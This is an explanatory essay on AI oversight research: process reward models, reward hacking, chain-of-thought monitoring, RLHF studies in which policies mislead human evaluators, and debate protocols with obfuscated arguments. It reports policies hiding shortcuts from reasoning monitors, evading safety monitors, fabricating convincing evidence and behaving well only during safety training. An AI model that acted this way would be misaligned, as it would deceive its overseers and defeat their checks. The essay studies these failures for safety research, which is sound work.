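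Uesato and colleagues argue that an assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many conversations can score well by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, an action may still change the user's preferences, but the change comes too late to affect that action's own rating, so training does not reinforce it. Developers could also penalise manipulation whenever they notice it, but Uesato and colleagues object that this only removes the manipulation people can detect.

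Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also argue that it has a negative "alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performs better, which should encourage developers to adopt it. However, they measured this advantage by using a PRM to select solutions, not to train a policy, and they say nobody knows how far it extends beyond mathematics.

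Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on one metric can almost always improve that metric, so developers will be tempted to abandon process supervision. They suggest that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that would blur the roles of its parts. One reader objected that the people running the system would have no reason to build in such a rule when commercial pressure discouraged it. Someone replied that they would have a selfish reason, because a system tuned only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar situations.

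Training one large policy against a PRM is only a rough version of what Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed, which was a system of separate parts with separate supervision. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is further still from their proposal, because it supervises outcomes indirectly. The safety argument applies only to judges that score the step itself, and for those it needs four premises:

1. A step is easier to judge than a result.
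2. Rewarding steps that a judge approves produces sound reasoning, not just convincing reasoning.
3. The judge keeps pace with the policy.
4. Where the judge fails, people or reference answers catch the error.

### Are steps easier to judge than results?

A reader can often check a short step against the lines before it without solving the whole problem. Step labels also give a reward model more information, because they show how much of a solution was right and where it failed. Lightman and colleagues point out that most of a language model's solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong teaches the reward model little.

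For some tasks, though, the result is easier to check than the reasoning. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 3 × 7 × 13 × 37 = 10,101 without knowing how someone found the factors. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where engineers can measure the chip's area and power consumption, but judging the design process takes detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

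This reply defends the premise by limiting it to tasks whose results are hard to check, but the steps of those tasks are often hard to check too. One line of a research proof may cite a theorem that takes days to understand. Small error rates also add up over a long argument. If a judge is right about each step 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every step correctly in 82% of 20-step chains, but in only 37% of 100-step chains.

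Worse, a chain of reasoning that misses a case may contain no false step before its conclusion. Someone who believes steps are easy to judge can answer that the policy should have to write "these cases cover every possibility" as a separate step for the judge to score. This would help with omissions that developers anticipate. But steps are then easy to judge only if someone has divided the task well, and Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves call this division the fundamental problem to solve.

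### Does approval produce sound reasoning?

If most of the steps a judge approves are sound, training against it should make sound steps more common. Uesato and colleagues add that the resulting reasoning should be easier for people to follow, because training favours steps that people understand. Experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs after the policy had trained against a learned verifier, and the results show that this kind of training can work.

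The policy earns its reward when the reward model approves its reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is sound. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compressed version of what developers want. Compression gives different behaviours the same score, possibly including a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The reward then doesn't favour the proof, and on a problem the policy can barely solve, the fabrication is much easier to produce. The policies that collapsed when trained against process reward models (PRMs) are extreme cases of this.

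*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October, describes a related failure. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the policy's written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. A policy can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

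The policy mostly learned not to mention its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the policy took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

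These figures imply that the number of silent shortcuts rose even faster than their share. If the features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while those the policy mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall therefore reflects how often the policy used certain words, and greatly overstates the fall in shortcuts it mentioned.

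In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although both were isolated runs, and the penalised one was small and not part of any production model.

Penalising mentions of shortcuts is different from rewarding correct steps. In Google's run, the shortcut was in the solution and the reasoning only described it, so the policy could change the description without changing its behaviour. In a mathematical proof, the written argument is the work that the judge scores. Deleting the words "I have not checked x = −2" from a solution to the square-root problem does not make the solution valid, and a judge that follows the mathematics would still reject it. Google's result is therefore direct evidence against training on reasoning that developers also want to use for monitoring, but only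 indirect evidence against PRMs.

The two cases become similar when a PRM penalizes admitting a gap more than the gap itself. Suppose it gives 0.4 to "I will assume this without proof" and 0.8 to the same assumption stated as a fact. The policy will learn to hide its assumptions, just as a policy learned to hide its shortcuts under Google's penalty. Rewarding a policy for accurately describing its own flaws, as in DeepSeekMath-V2's training, works against this, but only for flaws the verifier can find.

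Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal. This was at least the second such incident at Anthropic, and Redwood Research says it trusts the model's written reasoning less as a result.

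Leaving the reasoning unscored may not keep it honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a policy trained with a KL penalty, which discourages it from moving far from the original model, learned to hack its reward while its reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. The original model probably seldom wrote about cheating, so the penalty could unintentionally discourage the policy from admitting to it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that rewarding success can favour motivated reasoning, because a policy whose reasoning justifies a rewarded violation may receive more reward than one whose reasoning leads it to avoid the violation.

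### Which steps get the credit

Uesato and colleagues' argument about manipulation also requires that each step's reward not depend on what happens afterwards, a condition that PRM training often fails to meet. If developers combine the step scores into one reward for the whole chain, an early step earns credit for making later steps look good.

Suppose a policy can start a ten-step solution with either a justified first step or an unjustified assumption that makes the rest easy. The judge gives the justified step 0.95 and the harder steps after it 0.70 each. It gives the assumption 0.80 and the easy steps after it 0.95 each.

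| First step | Its own score | Mean score of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.950 | 0.725 |
| Unjustified assumption | 0.800 | 0.935 |

The judge scores the honest step higher, so a policy rewarded for each step separately would learn to write it. With the same judge and the same scores, a policy rewarded for the mean score across steps would learn to make the assumption instead.

Some good first steps, such as an unusual substitution, look pointless until later. When each step is rewarded separately, a policy can learn them only if the judge recognises their value in advance. This is part of what Uesato and colleagues mean when they say that process supervision requires more human understanding than outcome supervision.

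### Can the judge keep up?

A judge can be less capable than the policy if checking is easier than solving. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) supports this in a different setting, where one model reads another's reasoning to detect reward hacking in programming tasks. GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger reasoning model, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the reward also produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but OpenAI reports this benefit only for light optimisation.

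The weaker monitor had an advantage over a judge of proofs because a policy that plans to cheat may write down its plan. Recognising a stated plan takes less skill than finding a gap that an argument's author missed. Judges accept more wrong solutions from stronger policies partly because those solutions contain fewer obvious mistakes. Google's run suggests that the monitor could lose its advantage if training penalises what the policy writes.

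Baum describes how a policy can become so good at evading a monitor that the monitor no longer deters it. The policy earns reward for completing a task and loses reward if the monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 5. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, they lower the reward by 0.5 on average. If training makes the policy better at evasion, so that the monitor catches only 10%, violations raise the reward by 0.5 on average.

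Developers can respond by improving the judge as the policy improves. The retrained verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 is an encouraging example, but retraining doesn't always help. Lightman and colleagues retrained their main PRM between rounds of human labelling. In a smaller experiment, they repeatedly retrained the PRM that chose which solutions to label, but the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting judges were no better. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots.

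Baum accepts that better monitors help but describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which even one loss may be unacceptable. How serious this is depends on the consequences of losing. If a policy learns to fool a judge of school mathematics, developers lose a training run and can try again, but they may not get a second attempt if an undetected failure does serious harm outside training.

Retraining also requires information the old judge did not have, since its own labels would repeat its mistakes. Keeping pace therefore depends on someone or something else catching at least some of those mistakes.

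### Do people catch what the judge misses?

Checking against reference answers is the cheapest safeguard, but it works only for problems that someone has solved, and it misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. People can review the reasoning itself, even when there is no reference answer. But a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known experiment that seemed to show that training makes people's mistakes worse. The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy trains against a reward model that imitates people's judgements. It included two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In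 the programming task, it had to write a program that passed a set of tests.

Both policies had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked programs.

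They then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and those judging programs could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which policy produced them. Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but it had a large effect on the evaluators.

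| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the last column, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. With the specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

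The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the original tests, while the untrained policy's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

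Later work has weakened the case that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy received the passage, but the code cut it so short that in 86% to 88% of cases it no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, so its main way to raise its reward was to learn to persuade.

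Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. They also switched to a newer policy that could fit the whole passage and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, but kept their other changes, the policy learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, the training with the specific reward model, or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment they found milder flaws, including code that cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

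Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately gave the specific reward model too little information, because real supervisors cannot check a long document for every answer. In scalable oversight, the judge does often know too little to tell whether an answer is right, but that doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the policy, since a supervised AI system would normally know more than its supervisor. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about standard RLHF, but better evidence that people are a poor backup check when a policy cannot find the right answer and its judge can reward only plausibility.

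### What each use of a judge requires

The safety argument is usually about judges as a source of reward, but developers also use judges in ways that need less from them.

| Premise | Filter before human review | Reward alongside reference answers | Sole reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps are easier to judge than results | Useful, but any informative score will do | Needed to improve reasoning behind right answers | Needed |
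| Approval produces sound reasoning | Not needed unless the policy trains on the verdicts | Needed for the reasoning, not the final answer | Needed |
| The judge keeps pace | Needed whenever the policy changes | Needed to keep improving the reasoning | Needed throughout training |
| Something else catches errors | People must catch them | Reference answers catch wrong results | Only occasional checks by people can |

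A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong. Uesato and colleagues found that, on school word problems, withholding the 30% of answers that a PRM scored lowest cut the error rate of the answers given from 14.1% to 2.7%. The withheld answers contained about 87% of all the errors, and a person who reviewed only those answers would find about two in five wrong. But for every hundred questions, about two wrong answers would still reach users with no check beyond the PRM's score. A filter also becomes a reward if developers later train the policy on the solutions that passed.

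Combining a judge with reference answers limits the damage from exploitable errors in the judge. If the judge ranks only solutions that reach the right answer, as in the experiments where this combination helped, a policy gains nothing from a convincing argument for a wrong answer. It can still learn to support a lucky guess with reasoning that the judge rates highly. The larger uncertainty is whether careful reasoning carries over to problems without reference answers. Baum argues that a policy able to distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. Similarly, a policy that could recognise which problems had reference answers might reason carefully only on those.

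When a task has no reference answer, a judge has to serve as the sole reward, and Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted process supervision for such tasks. Developers can test a judge in this role on problems with known answers by hiding the answers from it and tracking the policy's true accuracy. This test can expose a bad judge, but a good result does not show that the judge would work on unsolved problems, where correct solutions are rarer and convincing mistakes can raise the policy's reward more.

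## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find: decomposition and debate

A careful enough reader could find nearly all the errors described so far. The PRM that accepted the wrong count of coloured balls missed an error a good student would notice, and Naik and colleagues got a model to detect errors it had overlooked just by changing the prompt. Better labels, better prompts or a stronger judge can reduce such failures. They help much less when an argument's conclusion is false but neither its author, its critics nor the judge can find the error. Researchers ran into such arguments while trying to extend human judgement to questions too large for one person to check.

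### Checking an argument by dividing it

Decomposition breaks a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it, then breaks up those subquestions in turn until the judge can answer each one directly. If every question in the resulting tree splits into ten, four levels of splitting produce 10,000 small questions, more than a judge would want to answer.

Debate avoids the need to answer every subquestion. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other in a zero-sum game. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form, one debater divides its argument into parts, the other picks the part it thinks is wrong, and they divide that part again. The judge examines only the small claim at the end. If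 each division produces ten parts, four choices are enough to reach one faulty claim among 10,000, provided that the opponent knows which part to pick each time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first debater traces the function's steps, and the dispute narrows to a single library call, then to which version of the library the live system uses. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

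Early theory showed that debate could let a judge with modest computing power supervise answers to problems in PSPACE, which includes problems thought to be far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But the result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find any flaw.

### How the problem came up

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played every part. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one much easier physics question wrong, so the debated problems were hard for them.

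At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions, or by making an ambiguous statement and settling its meaning later, when they knew which meaning they needed. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each trick. To counter ambiguity, for example, they let a debater question one of the opponent's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. Even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

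A debater defending a false answer looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports both claims the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

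A version in formal logic shows why the debater need not know where the flaw is. Let F be the false answer and A an unrelated claim that everyone considers 50% likely. The debater defends F with two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims prove F, which is false, so at least one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because its condition never holds. So exactly one claim is false, but identifying it requires finding out whether A is true. A slightly more elaborate split, using a new claim with a 50% chance of being true each time, turns every true claim into two true ones and the false claim into one true and one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. The debater who built the argument is no better able than anyone else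 to tell which one.

The honest debater may know that F is false, perhaps from a separate argument, but can only object that the argument contains an error somewhere and that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is sound. The two cases look much the same to the judge, and a judge who always sides with the objector will reject every long argument, including the sound ones.

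Factoring is a more concrete example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor the numbers used in cryptography. A debater who claims that such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into ten intervals and assert that each interval contains none. Both debaters know that at least one assertion is false, but neither can identify it without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to produce one proves little. The physics arguments worried them more because those resembled honest arguments.

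One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument is suspicious in this way. Someone replied that an expert's reasons may amount to a feeling, built up over many problems, that this approach makes things messy. That is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments. The experiments therefore show that the strategy exists and works on some problems, but not how widely it works.

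### What samples and small doubts add up to

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of including the wrong one, and would need to check 5,000 to have an even chance. Finding no error in 100 steps is also very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge initially thought the argument had a 50% chance of being sound, and the only alternative was a single wrong step, this result would raise that chance to about 50.3%.

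Sampling works much better for an argument that fails only if many steps are wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 steps are wrong, the same sample includes at least one of them about 64% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may let people trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

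A debater who cannot find a flaw can still assign a probability to each step, but this shifts the difficulty to the judge. Doubts about steps compound just as a judge's errors do. If 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is 0.37, so the argument as a whole is more likely wrong than right even though every step looks nearly certain. In the honest physics arguments, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think this is probably unreasonable to expect.

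The figure of 0.37 assumes that errors in the steps are independent. If we know only that each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, the chance that the whole argument is right could be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if the errors always occur together. It is 0 if there is always exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the 100, and an obfuscated argument is close to this case.

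Barnes and Christiano's rules allow for this by letting debaters state conditional probabilities. In the two-claim argument, the honest debater can describe the flaw accurately by saying that A is 50% likely and that the second claim is certainly false if A is true. But the judge still has to decide whom to believe, and the debaters may have spread their disagreement over hundreds of such statements.

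### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the roles so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and divides the supporting argument into subclaims. The estimator only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then picks one and states whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the next round divides that subclaim further.

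Suppose the estimator gave a claim the probability p, and its later probabilities for the parts of that claim imply the probability v. The prover's reward for the round is proportional to

s(v − p),

where s is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if it called the estimate too high and 0 if it raised no objection. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of v. The stakes rise from round to round, so that an honest prover who finally exposes a bad estimate gains more than it lost on the way.

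Suppose the prover divides a question into ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. Under the older rules, the opponent had to pick the false one, and after four such rounds a guessing opponent would reach the flaw in one debate out of 10,000. Under the new rules, the estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if the prover splits the claim the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover gains very little from exposing errors this small, so admitting that the flaw could be anywhere, which lost the debate under the older rules, is now a good reply.

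The guarantee consists of soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator with computing effort comparable to the prover's can keep the prover from gaining on average. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a positive reward against any estimator, if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its decomposition is stable. When both conditions hold for nearly all questions, training that reaches an equilibrium of the game produces a prover that answers nearly all of them correctly. A low average reward for the prover would show that training had not succeeded.

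A decomposition is stable if small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose the claim is that a majority of 12 studies favour a drug, and 8 appear to. If two of those eight, chosen at random, actually point the other way, the answer about each has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, one wrong step in a random place gives each step a 1% chance of error and always invalidates the proof, so ρ is 100.

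If stability fails, the protocol is still sound but no longer complete, because an estimator can defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety, since their protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They give mathematical proofs as an example of reasoning that depends precisely on individual subclaims, and suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for those parts and keeping debate for fuzzier evidence. The guarantee therefore helps least with mathematical reasoning, which is what most PRMs are trained to score.

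The theorem also holds only on average over questions, not for each one. The estimator's effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure in practice, so training would have to find the estimator in some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now among the paper's authors.

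In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on long-text tasks with checkable answers, in what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes an equilibrium that ordinary reinforcement learning may never reach.

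### Experiments with simpler debates

Most experiments use a simpler form of debate, in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a weaker model judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this form to train a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to both propose and criticise answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained further and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct, and the critic received the rest.

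Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts got worse, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Some of the added stability may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training is a less likely explanation for the higher peak, though the difference is only two points.

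The critic learned to fool the judge as well. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of its criticisms, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. Their main results depend on limits of at most 150 words. In a summary of the work under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even the short criticisms were full of capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. They don't object to the critic exaggerating, since developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. But they concede that the word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

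Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured when, without any training, a critic helps a judge. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody objects. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
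|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. They acknowledge that five pairings are few, but the conditions make sense. The conditions also suggest that obfuscated arguments would be a problem, because a critic might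 know that the answer was wrong, and so meet the first condition, but could not give the judge a specific error to check.

Other results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people corrected their judgements about scientific and technological discoveries after reading debates. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

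All these results concern errors in general, most of which a capable critic can find, so a good average score for debate is little evidence that it can handle obfuscated arguments. Irving has written that experiments since the original debate paper have been too weak in various ways to detect such arguments, and he hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets built to provoke the problem.

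### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026 Irving, now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could end in catastrophe, for 90 minutes. In *Transcript*, gustaf (2026) published the text of the debate, which covered scalable oversight in more depth than any other subject. They began by listing beliefs that each suspected the other would reject. Yudkowsky's first was that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot achieve "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Irving strongly disagreed.

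That opening disagreement is about what institutions can manage, which no theorem about debate could settle. Irving's published work treats obfuscated arguments as a research problem with specific unresolved parts, such as the stability condition and the lack of suitable experiments. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could accept the whole theorem and still expect failure, because the theorem assumes that developers set up the right game, train to its equilibrium and act on a result showing that training has failed.

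Christiano, who co-wrote both the original proposal and the account of obfuscated arguments, does not fully share either position. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution.

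### A PRM has no opponent

The sampling problem does not apply to a PRM, because it scores every step. Barnes and Christiano themselves point out that anyone able to check enough steps can skip the debate, have both sides write out their full arguments, and check those arguments with a model trained to imitate a human checker. If each step is simple enough for the PRM to judge reliably, it can catch even a single false one.

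Checking every step produces more false alarms, as checking a single proof repeatedly does. For a correct 10,000-step argument to pass half the time, the PRM could wrongly flag at most about one correct step in 14,000.

A harder problem is that written steps are often not simple to check. "This interval contains no factor" is one line, but checking it could take more computation than anyone has. A PRM can only estimate how often lines like it are true. If it gives 0.99 to each of 100 such steps, the minimum and the mean are both 0.99 and the product is 0.37, whether the chain is sound or has exactly one false step, so no cut-off separates the two cases. A developer who uses the product and a strict threshold would reject both the sound chain and the wrong one, which resembles the unstable case of prover-estimator debate.

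A policy could produce such chains without intending to deceive, because the recipe works even if the policy doesn't know where the flaw is. Training only has to reward claims that the PRM rates as likely and that lead to a definite answer. The runs described earlier give no direct evidence of this, because policies trained against PRMs mostly learned much cruder tricks first.

A PRM, unlike a judge in a debate, is given no argument that the conclusion is false. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges heard only one adviser and became less accurate as the adviser became stronger, because they agreed with it more often. A PRM that reads a single chain is in a similar position. As with a missing case, a judge trained on outcomes may do better. Developers could also ask a second model for the best argument for a different answer. In the example of the number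 that is too large to factor, that argument would be the quick test for primality, and the judge could reject the claim without examining any intervals.
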